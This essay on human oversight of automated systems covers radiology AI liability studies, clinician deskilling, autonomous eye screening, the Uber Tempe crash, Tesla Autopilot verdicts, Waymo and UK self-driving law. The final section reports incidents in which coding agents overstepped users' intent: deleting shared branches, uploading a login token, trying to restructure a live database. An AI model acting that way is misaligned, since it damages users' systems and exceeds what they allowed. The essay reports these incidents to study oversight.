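Courts have traditionally held the clinician responsible for a missed diagnosis, according to the review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology* observed in 2020 that courts in Britain and Ireland had seemed reluctant to hold software developers liable. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41 per cent of radiologists expected the radiologist to be held responsible for an AI error, and another 41 per cent favoured sharing responsibility with the manufacturer.

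The FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI output before anyone acts on it, according to the BMJ (2026). Payment, device approval and liability are all tied to the clinician who signs off, so it is hard to tell which of the three keeps the practice in place.

### What mock jurors punish

Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues published a randomised study of radiologists' perceived liability in NEJM AI in June 2025. More than 1,300 American adults took part, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). Each read about a patient who was suing a radiologist for missing either a brain bleed or lung cancer. The radiologist always made the same mistake, but the researchers varied what the participants learned about the AI. These are the results for the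 brain bleed:

| What participants learned | Share who found the radiologist at fault |
|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and is wrong about 1% of the scans it calls normal | 34% |
| The AI found the bleed | 73% |
| The AI found the bleed, but half of its alarms are false | 49% |

In the lung cancer case, 79 per cent blamed the radiologist when the AI had found the tumour and 64 per cent when it had not. Bernstein concluded that missing something the AI found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it with no AI. Some hospitals keep the AI's findings permanently with the images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, so a patient's lawyer could show the jury what the radiologist dismissed. Jurors are also prone to hindsight bias. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who warned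 that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors struggle to excuse the radiologist who missed it.

A hypothetical example shows what these verdicts encourage. Suppose that 10 scans in 1,000 show a bleed, that the AI finds nine of them, that a radiologist reading alone finds eight, and that their mistakes are independent. Suppose also that every missed bleed leads to a trial in which jurors hear no error rates and reach verdicts like those in the table.

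| How the radiologist works | Bleeds missed | Verdicts against the radiologist |
|---|---|---|
| Has no AI | 2 | 1.1 |
| Has AI but ignores it | 2 | 1.4 |
| Accepts whatever the AI reports | 1 | 0.5 |
| Reads every scan and also accepts the AI's correct alarms | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Verdicts like these give radiologists a reason to check scans properly, but they can get most of the benefit by deferring to the AI. A radiologist who switches from ignoring the AI to following it avoids 0.9 verdicts with no extra work. Reading every scan properly avoids only another 0.4, and that benefit shrinks as the AI improves. The table doesn't count the healthy patients sent for more tests when a radiologist accepts every alarm, and few of them would sue.

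Other experiments show that jurors do not always reward doctors for deferring to AI. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) gave 2,000 American adults one of four scenarios in which an AI recommended standard or unusual treatment and a doctor accepted or rejected the advice. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 1,202 Americans, 1,358 German laypeople and 248 German physicians. The physicians mattered because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

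In both studies, the patient was harmed after the doctor chose a chemotherapy dose. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans in the newer study rated the reasonableness of a doctor who accepted it at 5.45 out of 7 and one who rejected it at 4.74. German physicians gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, accepting and rejecting it scored about the same in all three groups, so following the AI improved a doctor's rating only when the AI agreed with standard practice. Every average was above the middle of the scale, so the typical participant still found the doctor fairly reasonable.

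*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, a follow-up by Bernstein's group, comes closest to testing whether jurors are more lenient towards radiologists who check. In the study, 282 people read about another missed brain bleed. The radiologist looked at the scan either once, with the AI's result already available, or twice, before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75 per cent found the radiologist at fault after one look, compared with 53 per cent after two, although the radiologist missed the bleed in both versions.

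The participants could not know how carefully the radiologist had looked either time. They gave credit for a procedural step, which a hospital can put in its rules and prove from its records. Brian Sheppard, a law professor and co-author, says in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* that findings like these can help hospitals decide which products to buy, which workflow to require and when to settle. A hospital that took this advice might adopt the second look because it impresses jurors, without finding out whether it catches more bleeds.

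All these experiments used short written scenarios, whereas real jurors hear opposing experts and argue with each other. Most malpractice claims also never reach a jury. Every scenario ended in harm, so the experiments don't show what happens to the far larger number of careless approvals that turn out to be right.

### Whether doctors notice a failing machine

Reading the scan before consulting the AI is a form of cognitive forcing, which *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found can reduce over-reliance. A medical experiment that appeared in November 2026 got a less encouraging result.

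In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians in Germany to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told the physicians that the AI had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Without warning, they then lowered its accuracy from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60 per cent in the second ten, 50 per cent in the third ten and zero in the last ten. Half the physicians saw the AI's answer first, while the others had to give their own answer first and could then change it.

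The physicians' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. Those who answered before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall than the others, and they did worse in the last block, at 52 per cent against 64.6 per cent. Their first answers stayed about as accurate throughout, but they often switched from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, and their confidence in their own judgement fell. Only six of the 48 physicians mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

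Whether this counts as failed oversight depends on what the physicians' results are compared with. In the last block every AI answer was wrong, so a physician could be right only by overriding it, and on average they did so 58 per cent of the time. That is far better than letting the AI decide alone, but worse than the physicians did without the AI. In the first block, the AI alone would have scored 90 per cent, and the physicians lowered that to 81. A hospital would need to know which situation it was in to say whether the reviewer was helping.

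The study has several limits. Eighteen of the 48 "physicians" were final-year medical students, and only 11 were experienced doctors. They heard recordings in a quiet room and had no patient to examine. The AI's accuracy declined in the same order for everyone, so tiredness may have contributed to the results. In the last block, the researchers paired each sound with a picture of a different one, which may have confused people regardless of the AI. A hospital's AI is unlikely to go from 90 per cent accuracy to zero within 40 cases. A slower decline would probably be harder to notice, though the hospital would have more time to find it by other means.

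The second look that jurors favoured may therefore add less safety than they assume. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that a second reader helps only when the two readers fail on different cases, and recommends that hospitals measure how often a clinician and a model make the same mistakes. Hospitals could also use that measurement to judge whether a second look is worth a radiologist's time.

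Doctors who use AI may also lose the skill they need to check it. A 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks for growths in the bowel with a camera, seemed to find such a loss. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews the study's design. Four Polish centres began using AI for some examinations in late 2021 and continued to do others without it. The researchers compared unaided examinations from the three months before AI was introduced with those from the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. The 19 doctors had an average of 28 years' experience.

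However, the doctors saw different patients before and after. Zhou notes that the study may not have chosen the later patients at random and did not report how long doctors spent searching, which strongly affects what they find. The fall is harder to dismiss because the later group had more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so detection should have risen slightly. On the other hand, the average number of adenomas found per examination did not fall significantly, and the doctors found six cancers before and eight after.

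A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped. Experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, but after they stopped using it they kept none of the gain once the results were adjusted for differences between patients.

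The Norwegian study is larger and followed each doctor over time, so it weakens the case for rapid deskilling. It does not rule out a smaller effect, since its margin of error for experienced doctors still allows a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. The Polish doctors were also switching between examinations with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. The Polish doctors may have kept their skills but searched less hard on days without AI because they had grown used to its help. If so, the effect might disappear once they stopped using AI altogether. Neither study followed doctors for the many years it might take a profession to lose the ability to work without AI.

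### One reading instead of two in Sweden

In most European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that tested whether AI could safely replace one of these readings. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to ordinary double reading or to a system in which AI first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

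| Measure | Two radiologists | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.76 | 1.55 |

The last difference could easily be due to chance, but the trial showed the AI system was not meaningfully worse on that measure. Interim results had already shown 44 per cent less reading work, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. That is roughly what a programme would save if 88 per cent of mammograms went to one radiologist and 12 per cent to two.

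If the remaining radiologists had recalled every woman with a high AI score, about 12 per cent of healthy women would have had a false alarm. Only 1.5 per cent did, so the radiologists must have decided against recalling most of the women with high scores. The trial can't show how much the single reader added for the low-risk majority, because no group had its low-risk mammograms cleared by software alone. About 97 per cent of screening mammograms are normal, and the contracting paradox suggests that it is hard to pay for attention when problems are so rare.

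Many Swedish regions have begun to use the method. They run and pay for the screening themselves, so they keep the savings when a radiologist reads fewer images. Sweden also compensates injured patients without requiring them to prove a doctor was at fault, so a radiologist's signature matters less legally than it does in the United States. The Swedish experience therefore fits the liability explanation and an explanation based on payment equally well.

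### Devices that report without a doctor

The clearest exception in the United States is screening for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, software that examines photographs of the retina and decides without a doctor whether the patient should see an eye specialist. A rival, EyeArt, followed in 2020, according to BlueCross BlueShield of South Carolina's *Retinal Telescreening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. Staff in an ordinary clinic can take the photographs and give patients the result during the same visit.

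Autonomous reading got its own billing code in 2021. The insurer Anthem's *Clinical UM Guideline* lists it beside two older codes for people who read the same photographs remotely.

| Billing code | Who reads the photographs | Early payment |
|---|---|---|
| 92227 | Clinical staff | About $16 in 2019 |
| 92228 | A physician or other qualified professional | About $37 in 2019 |
| 92229 | Software | $54.51 from several regional Medicare contractors |

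The 2019 figures come from Retinal Physician's *Reimbursement for teleophthalmology for remote diabetic eye screening*. The software price comes from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Medicare carrier underprices new AI screening code*, which criticized another contractor's lower price. Medicare later adopted a national rate, a decision that IDx-DR's maker, Digital Diagnostics, called historic.

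Digital Diagnostics has also said that it accepts liability for its device's errors when clinics use it as intended. Clinics remain responsible for their own mistakes, such as failing to refer a patient after a positive result. A company can make this promise more easily for a product with one narrow task, because it can estimate how often the product will be wrong.

So an American clinic can use AI without a doctor's signature, get paid for it and leave much of the legal risk with the manufacturer. Yet Sylvia (2024), in *AI imaging helps enhance early diabetic retinopathy detection and improve patient outcomes*, reports that a study of records covering 107 million patients at 62 healthcare organisations found slow adoption, which suggests that liability is not the only obstacle. Fewer than 5 per cent of the diabetic patients had any eye imaging for diabetic retinopathy, and very few of those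 had the AI version, according to Ophthalmology Times' *Study examines the use of AI-based detection of diabetic retinopathy*.

Use has probably grown since then. Doctors can now order one rival product's test and see the result within Epic, a widely used medical records system, according to Retinal Physician's *DR screening integrated into Epic EMR*. KFF Health News describes a group of clinics that did about 700 of these examinations in a year and found disease in nearly a quarter. Atta (2026), *AI-Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care*, reports that each diagnosed case cost about 52 per cent less than with referral to a physician. But patients and their carers got most of that saving, through fewer trips and less time off work. The clinic has to buy the camera and train the staff, so it may have little reason to adopt the test quickly.

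Scotland has used automated triage for diabetic eye screening since 2011. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* argues that successful screening depends on a central programme, which the United States lacks. Such a programme can set one rule for all clinics on who has to read an image, while each American clinic has to decide this and buy the equipment on its own.

General radiology is harder to automate than eye screening for at least two further reasons. First, a retinal device screens for one condition, but a chest X-ray ordered for pneumonia may also show a tumour or a broken rib, and patients expect the radiologist to mention it. Second, the eye devices mostly added a new test in clinics where no specialist had been reading the photographs, while hospital software that reported alone would take over work that radiologists are already paid to do. Radiologists have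 a reason to resist that, and the hospital would have no equivalent fee to collect.

One way around the first difficulty is to let software clear only scans that look entirely normal. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark, which allows a company to sell a device in the EU, for software that does this with chest X-rays. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara obtained the first CE mark for breast screening software of this kind (Constantin, *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, 2026). It can report clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. All other mammograms still go to at least one radiologist (Pixel Magazine, *IA alemã recebe primeira aprovação CE para dispensar radiologista*, 2026).

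Vara's product would remove the single radiologist reading that the Swedish trial kept for low-risk women. Its new CE mark does not require screening programmes to allow this, and it is too early to know how many will. The most recent American decisions still keep the radiologist, since DeepHealth's tool only assists a doctor and the report-writing products have no clearance yet.

According to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), the law professor Nicholson Price wants the FDA and medical organisations to test how AI performs with minimal supervision by clinicians. Those tests would at least show whether the software needs a doctor's supervision. He also wants experts to check random samples once a product is in use.

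Random samples work less well when errors are rare. Suppose software clears 50,000 mammograms a year and radiologists re-read a random 2,000 of them. If one cleared mammogram in 1,000 contains a visible cancer, they should find about two. If the software deteriorates and that rate doubles, they should find about four, but nearly a quarter of the time they would still find two or fewer.

Breast screening has a better source of evidence, because a cancer that the software misses will often cause symptoms before the next appointment. The Swedish researchers counted these cancers to see whether their system was safe. A programme that does the same could judge its software by what happens to patients, although it would have to wait up to two years for the results. Most hospitals have no comparable record for the scans they report as normal.

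## Drivers who supervise self-driving software

A driver who supervises self-driving software may have two seconds to notice and correct a mistake, while a radiologist can look at a scan twice. Cars are also a useful comparison because one company gave up on human supervisors early and now runs a large service without them, on the same streets as millions of cars that still need a driver's attention.

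Engineers classify automated cars using a scale from SAE International, a professional body. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, describes the three levels relevant here in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

| Level | What the person must do | Who usually answers for the driving |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Watch the road throughout and be ready to take over at any moment | The driver |
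| 3 | Stay in the driver's seat and take over when the car asks | The maker or the driver, depending on the country and the moment |
| 4 | Nothing, within set limits such as a mapped city | The company that runs the car |

The level depends on the job the maker gives the person, not on how well the software drives. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" can steer through a city, but Tesla classes it as level 2 because the driver must watch. California requires a permit only to test cars at level 3 or above, so Tesla did not need one. After a crash, Tesla can also point out that the driver had agreed to pay attention. Unlike the firm in the earlier cost comparison, which paid for its reviewer's signature, a maker of level 2 cars pays nothing for supervision because its customers do it.

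### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo testing Uber's driving software struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was aiming for level 4, but during tests it relied on an operator, in this case Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road and intervene in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

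| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, not in the car's path | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the lane, and planned to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicted a collision and held back braking for one second | Looked up about a second before impact |
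| 0.2 | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Handed over control | Turned the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. They had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. The delay gave the operator a chance to act, but the software did not alert her when the delay began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not just to lessen the impact.

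Uber had also disabled Volvo's automatic emergency brakes during tests, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not rank conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash. Its emergency brakes prevented the collision in 17 and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's brakes on, so it could have kept them on during the earlier tests. Uber told investigators that its revised software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019).

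Vasquez's phone was streaming a television show. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, including once for 26.5 seconds. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The agency named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

But it also found that Uber had done little to keep its operators attentive. Five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each test car from two people to one, who had to both watch the road and record the software's behaviour on a tablet. As in the dispute over train crews, the second person had been a backup as well as a worker. Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors said they rarely reviewed the videos. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode without a reprimand,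 and Uber had given her a performance award for professionalism, collaboration and initiative, none of which measured whether she watched the road. If her earlier trips resembled the last one, a supervisor who watched a few minutes of video would have seen the problem.

### Who took the blame

Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Newsday, 2023). According to ABC15, the plea agreement would turn the conviction into a misdemeanour if she completed probation.

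This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which a person takes the blame for a system they had little control over, but Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, who had no direct reading of the water level. She had a clear view of the road, a brake pedal and the authority to use it. She also broke a rule against using a phone, so some of the blame was hers even if Uber designed everything else badly.

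The term fits better when applied to a longer period than the last six seconds. Vasquez could stop the car on any given night, but she had no say in the size of the crew, the missing alert or the disabled brakes. Uber also knew, or should have known, that attention fades. The NTSB cites decades of research showing this, in settings from air traffic control to ships. A company that relies on people to watch alone for hours at a time should expect some of them to stop looking.

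So her oversight was nominal, though she had the means to make it effective. Uber was in the best position to discover the problem, but the criminal case dealt only with her conduct. Uber changed its practices only after a fatal crash, a federal investigation and an outside review. It put a second operator back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift, and installed cameras that alert both the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

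### A jury puts a third of the fault on Tesla

In 2023 two California juries sided with Tesla in lawsuits over Autopilot, its level 2 system for steering and speed control. A Florida jury found against Tesla in August 2025 in *Benavides v. Tesla*, which concerned a crash in Key Largo in April 2019. George McGee was driving a Model S with Autopilot on when he dropped his phone. As he bent to look for it, the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV and the two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

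Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. He had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, had failed to make sure they paid attention, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Jurors put 67 per cent of the fault on McGee and 33 per cent on Tesla. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) puts Tesla's share of the losses at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and reports a further $200 million in punitive damages.

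The punitive damages matter most for a maker's incentives. Without them, Tesla would have paid only a third of the total compensation of about $129 million, because its customer was inattentive. Instead, it owes almost twice that total. A maker that expects such verdicts can't assume that a driver's promise to watch will protect it, even when the driver plainly broke the promise.

That month Tesla asked the judge to throw out the verdict, and she refused in February 2026. Electrek (2026), a news site on electric cars, reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial and that dozens of similar cases are under way. Tesla has settled others, including two over crashes in California in 2019, one of which killed a 15-year-old boy. Confidential settlements compensate the victims but set no precedent, so other makers learn little from them about what a court would require.

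The appeal is before the Eleventh Circuit, the court that upheld the two-person train crew rule. Several groups, including the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), filed briefs supporting Tesla in July 2026. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to reverse the verdict or at least cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If the court calculated the cap from Tesla's $42.6 million share of the compensation, Tesla would still owe about $170 million in total.

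The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) urged the court not to create a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. The concern is reasonable, since a jury that sees one terrible crash can always imagine a feature that would have prevented it. But if makers have to adopt only standard features, each has less reason to improve its driver monitoring while its competitors' monitoring stays weak. Industry custom could then lock in oversight that exists only on paper, as the earlier cost comparison suggested.

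### Whether monitoring restores attention

Regulators have mostly responded to inattentive drivers by asking carmakers to monitor them. After a fatal Tesla crash in Williston, Florida, in 2016, the NTSB, which can only make recommendations, urged six makers of level 2 systems to find better ways to detect whether a driver is engaged. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can order recalls, investigated Autopilot for more than two years, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger warnings through a software update. Four months later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the update worked, because updated cars had also crashed. The European Union now requires all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers.

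Makers monitor drivers in two main ways. A sensor in the steering wheel can detect a hand's pressure, but a driver can keep a hand on the wheel while reading a phone. A camera can follow the driver's eyes. In Tempe, seven of Vasquez's downward glances in the last three minutes lasted at least three seconds, so a camera with a three-second limit would have set off an alarm seven times before or during the crash.

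Alarms get drivers to look up, but the effect may not last. IIHS researchers followed 14 people who drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about a month. The drivers usually responded to a reminder within seconds and learned to avoid the stronger warnings that followed. But as they got used to the pattern, they did other things more often around the time of the reminders, and looked away sooner once the alerts stopped. A stricter monitor would allow less inattention, but drivers who find it annoying may switch the whole system off or buy another make of car.

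A driver can also look at a hazard and fail to react. In 2018 Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo had 76 people supervise a car on a test track. The car drove almost perfectly for about half an hour and then failed to avoid an object in its lane. Twenty-one people hit the object while looking at it. Reminders and instructions about the car's limits didn't prevent this, and some of the drivers had expected the car to handle it. A camera would have recorded these drivers as attentive, so regulators who measure only eye movements could approve a system whose drivers watch the road but don't step in.

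Planting errors would detect this failure in an office, but on a public road it could kill someone. Carmakers can test drivers on a track or in a simulator, as Volvo did, but they can't easily test the same driver after two years of uneventful commuting, when that driver is likely to trust the car most.

Supervising the software gets harder as it improves. Suppose that software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and its driver catches 95 per cent of them, missing one every 200,000 miles. If the software becomes ten times as reliable but the driver now catches only half of its mistakes, the driver still misses one every 200,000 miles. These figures are invented, and drivers may not become that careless. But with the more reliable software, someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would need to step in only about once every eight years, without knowing when.

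### How Waymo gave up on supervision

Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo, ran into this problem in 2013. It had lent employees with long commutes a motorway driving system called AutoPilot. They could take their hands off the wheel but had to stay alert, and the company told them that a camera in the car would film them. The videos showed one driver texting and another falling asleep, according to Crider (2020), which draws on a talk by John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive.

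A couple of days after the napping incident, the company decided to work only on cars that need no human help, according to Lincoln Daily News' *Google ditched autopilot driving feature*. Krafcik said drivers had trouble taking over because they had "lost contextual awareness". In Jalopnik's *Google's Waymo Asked People To Test Its Semi-Autonomous Car Tech*, he described the decision as taking the human "completely out of the loop".

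Waymo first gave this account of its decision publicly four years later, when it had a commercial reason to criticize a rival approach. It has not published how many testers stopped watching or for how long. The cameras only recorded the testers, whereas a modern system sounds an alarm. But the testers were employees who knew that their employer could see them, and private owners have less reason to keep watching the road. The decision also meant giving up a product that Waymo might have sold within a few years, and the company opened its driverless service to the public only in 2020.

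Waymo says its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Quartz (2026) put the total at just over 220 million at the end of March, so the fleet was covering about four million miles a week. Waymo still employs people who answer questions from its cars remotely, such as how to get past a blocked road. But the car has to recognise when it needs help, and nobody has to watch it in case it doesn't.

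| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

The company's own figures amount to 82 per cent fewer injury crashes and 95 per cent fewer serious ones than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The human rate for all injuries includes an upward adjustment for crashes not reported to the police. The comparison leaves out freeways. It also covers only 271 million miles, which is too short a distance to measure the rate of fatal crashes well, because American drivers have roughly one per 100 million miles.

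For an independent check, IIHS researchers went through crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial bumps, and kept the crashes that a person would normally report to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68 per cent fewer of these crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer injury crashes. The advantage ranged from 76 per cent in Phoenix to 35 per cent in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the sample was small and Waymo did 4 per cent worse. The institute could not calculate rates for other companies, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

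Both comparisons are between Waymo and ordinary drivers, some of whom are drunk or tired, so they don't show that a driverless car is safer than the same car with an attentive supervisor. They do show that removing the human doesn't have to make the roads more dangerous than they already are, which is the relevant test for a city deciding whether to allow the service.

Waymo's driverless cars have done less well on freeways. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred them from freeways after three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 and a separate incident involved highway patrol vehicles (Technopolis News, *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide*, 2026). The DMV called the incursions an imminent hazard. It had restricted Waymo after similar incidents in May, and the company's corrections had not solved the problem. Waymo then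 paused freeway rides everywhere, which affected five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Its cars kept running on ordinary streets, and it will continue testing with trained human specialists (EconoTimes, *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction*, 2026).

The suspension shows a weakness in Waymo's software, but also an advantage of having no driver to blame. The DMV's single order to Waymo covered all of the company's cars in the state. If three level 2 cars had entered the same closure, police could have ticketed their drivers, and the maker might never have heard about it.

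### Laws that make the company responsible

Traffic laws were written for human drivers, so lawmakers have had to decide who takes the driver's place when a car has none. Until July 2026, police in California had no way to ticket a driverless car for an ordinary traffic offence. They can now send a notice of the violation to the company.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further. The government decides whether a car can drive itself at least as safely as a careful and competent human driver. Each approved car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", usually its maker or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives. Regulators can fine this company or suspend its approval. If the car carries no one who could take over, a licensed operator has further duties. A person in the driver's seat while the car drives itself is a "user-in-charge" and can't be prosecuted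 for the way it drives. Under an earlier law, the car's insurer pays crash victims and can then try to recover the money from the maker.

Under the Act, a car travels autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A maker therefore can't have its car approved as self-driving and also count on the person inside to catch the car's mistakes. A car that needs a watchful driver is legally an ordinary car, and the driver remains responsible. The Act also makes it an offence to market such a car in a way that could lead people to think it drives itself.

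The user-in-charge still has to take over when the car signals, and becomes responsible again once the warning period ends. That could put the blame back on a person who was asleep or slow to understand the situation. The Act is meant to prevent this by requiring a warning that the person can notice and enough time to respond. Nobody has tested these provisions in court, since the government planned to bring the full system into force only in the second half of 2027.

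Giving the driver a long enough warning also requires very capable software. At 60 mph a car travels 880 feet in ten seconds. If an obstacle becomes visible 300 feet ahead, the car has to handle it alone because the driver can't take over in time. Level 3 software must therefore handle almost every emergency that level 4 software would. Its maker takes on much of the liability, but the customer still has to stay awake in the driver's seat.

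This may explain why so few people can buy a level 3 car. Mercedes sold Drive Pilot, a level 3 system for certain motorways, in Germany from 2022 and later in California and Nevada. Mercedes accepted responsibility for the driving while the system was on. In early 2026 it left Drive Pilot out of its updated S-Class after weak demand, and promoted a level 2 system that works in far more places. General Motors has announced an "eyes-off" car for 2028. In July 2026 the IIHS still described level 3 vehicles as very rare.

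### Why supervised and driverless cars coexist

A big difference between the two kinds of car is that Waymo has to pay its safety drivers, while Tesla's customers supervise their own cars unpaid. If Waymo's fleet averages 20 mph and a safety driver costs $25 an hour, supervising four million miles a week would take 200,000 hours and cost $5 million. Waymo saves that money by removing the driver. Tesla would save nothing by relieving its customers of the duty to watch, and would take on liability that they and their insurers now carry. Tesla's own taxi service, where it does pay the supervisors, supports this explanation. Tesla launched the service in Austin in 2025 with an employee in each car and began offering some rides without one in January 2026, while still requiring private owners to supervise.

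Driverless cars can share streets with supervised ones, which counts against lock-in across the industry. Waymo needed permits and a great deal of money, but it did not need any other carmaker to switch. By contrast, a southern railway that changed its gauge alone lost its connections to its neighbours.

Supervised cars also exist for a good technical reason. Waymo's service operates in mapped areas with expensive sensors, and the company can withdraw it from freeways overnight. A private owner expects to drive anywhere, including on roads that the software handles badly. As long as no maker can sell a car that handles every road, level 2 may be the best available product for people who want some help, and its survival is not evidence of an inefficiency that could be fixed.

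Liability could still keep drivers watching after the software no longer needs them. Suppose a maker sells a million driverless cars that each travel 10,000 miles a year and have injury crashes at the same rate as Waymo's. Together, the cars would have 6,700 injury crashes a year. If the maker were liable for a quarter of these at $100,000 each, it would pay about $168 per car a year, which it could easily add to the price. One verdict the size of *Benavides* would add $243 per car that year. A cautious maker might prefer to keep the driver responsible, even if its customers would gladly pay the extra cost.

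But the *Benavides* verdict was about a level 2 car. If the appeals court upholds it and similar verdicts follow, the level 2 label will protect makers less, and they will have less to lose by accepting responsibility openly. If the court reverses it, a maker could keep improving its software and still tell customers to watch the road. The clearest sign of lock-in would be a private car that matched Waymo's record on the roads its owners use but was still sold as level 2.

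## Programmers who approve the actions of coding agents

A coding agent needs supervision too, but unlike a car at 60 mph, it can stop and wait for a person's approval. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, relied on this when it designed its agent, Claude Code. In 2026 it measured how much its reviewers caught and found that it was very little. Within months, it made an automated check the default.

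### One question before every command

A coding agent is a language model with access to a programmer's computer. The programmer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it has finished. Claude Code's original default, which Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* calls "purposefully conservative", required the user's approval for every file edit and command. The program displayed the command and waited for the user to answer.

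The caution had a good reason. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists mistakes from the company's incident log. One agent misread an instruction and deleted branches (separate lines of work on the same code) from a shared server. Another uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to restructure a live database. In each case the agent was acting to complete the user's task but went further than the user had intended.

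Programmers seemed well placed to catch such mistakes because they know what they asked for, can usually read a command, and can refuse it before it does any harm. They can also take hours to decide, while the operator in Tempe had a few seconds to react.

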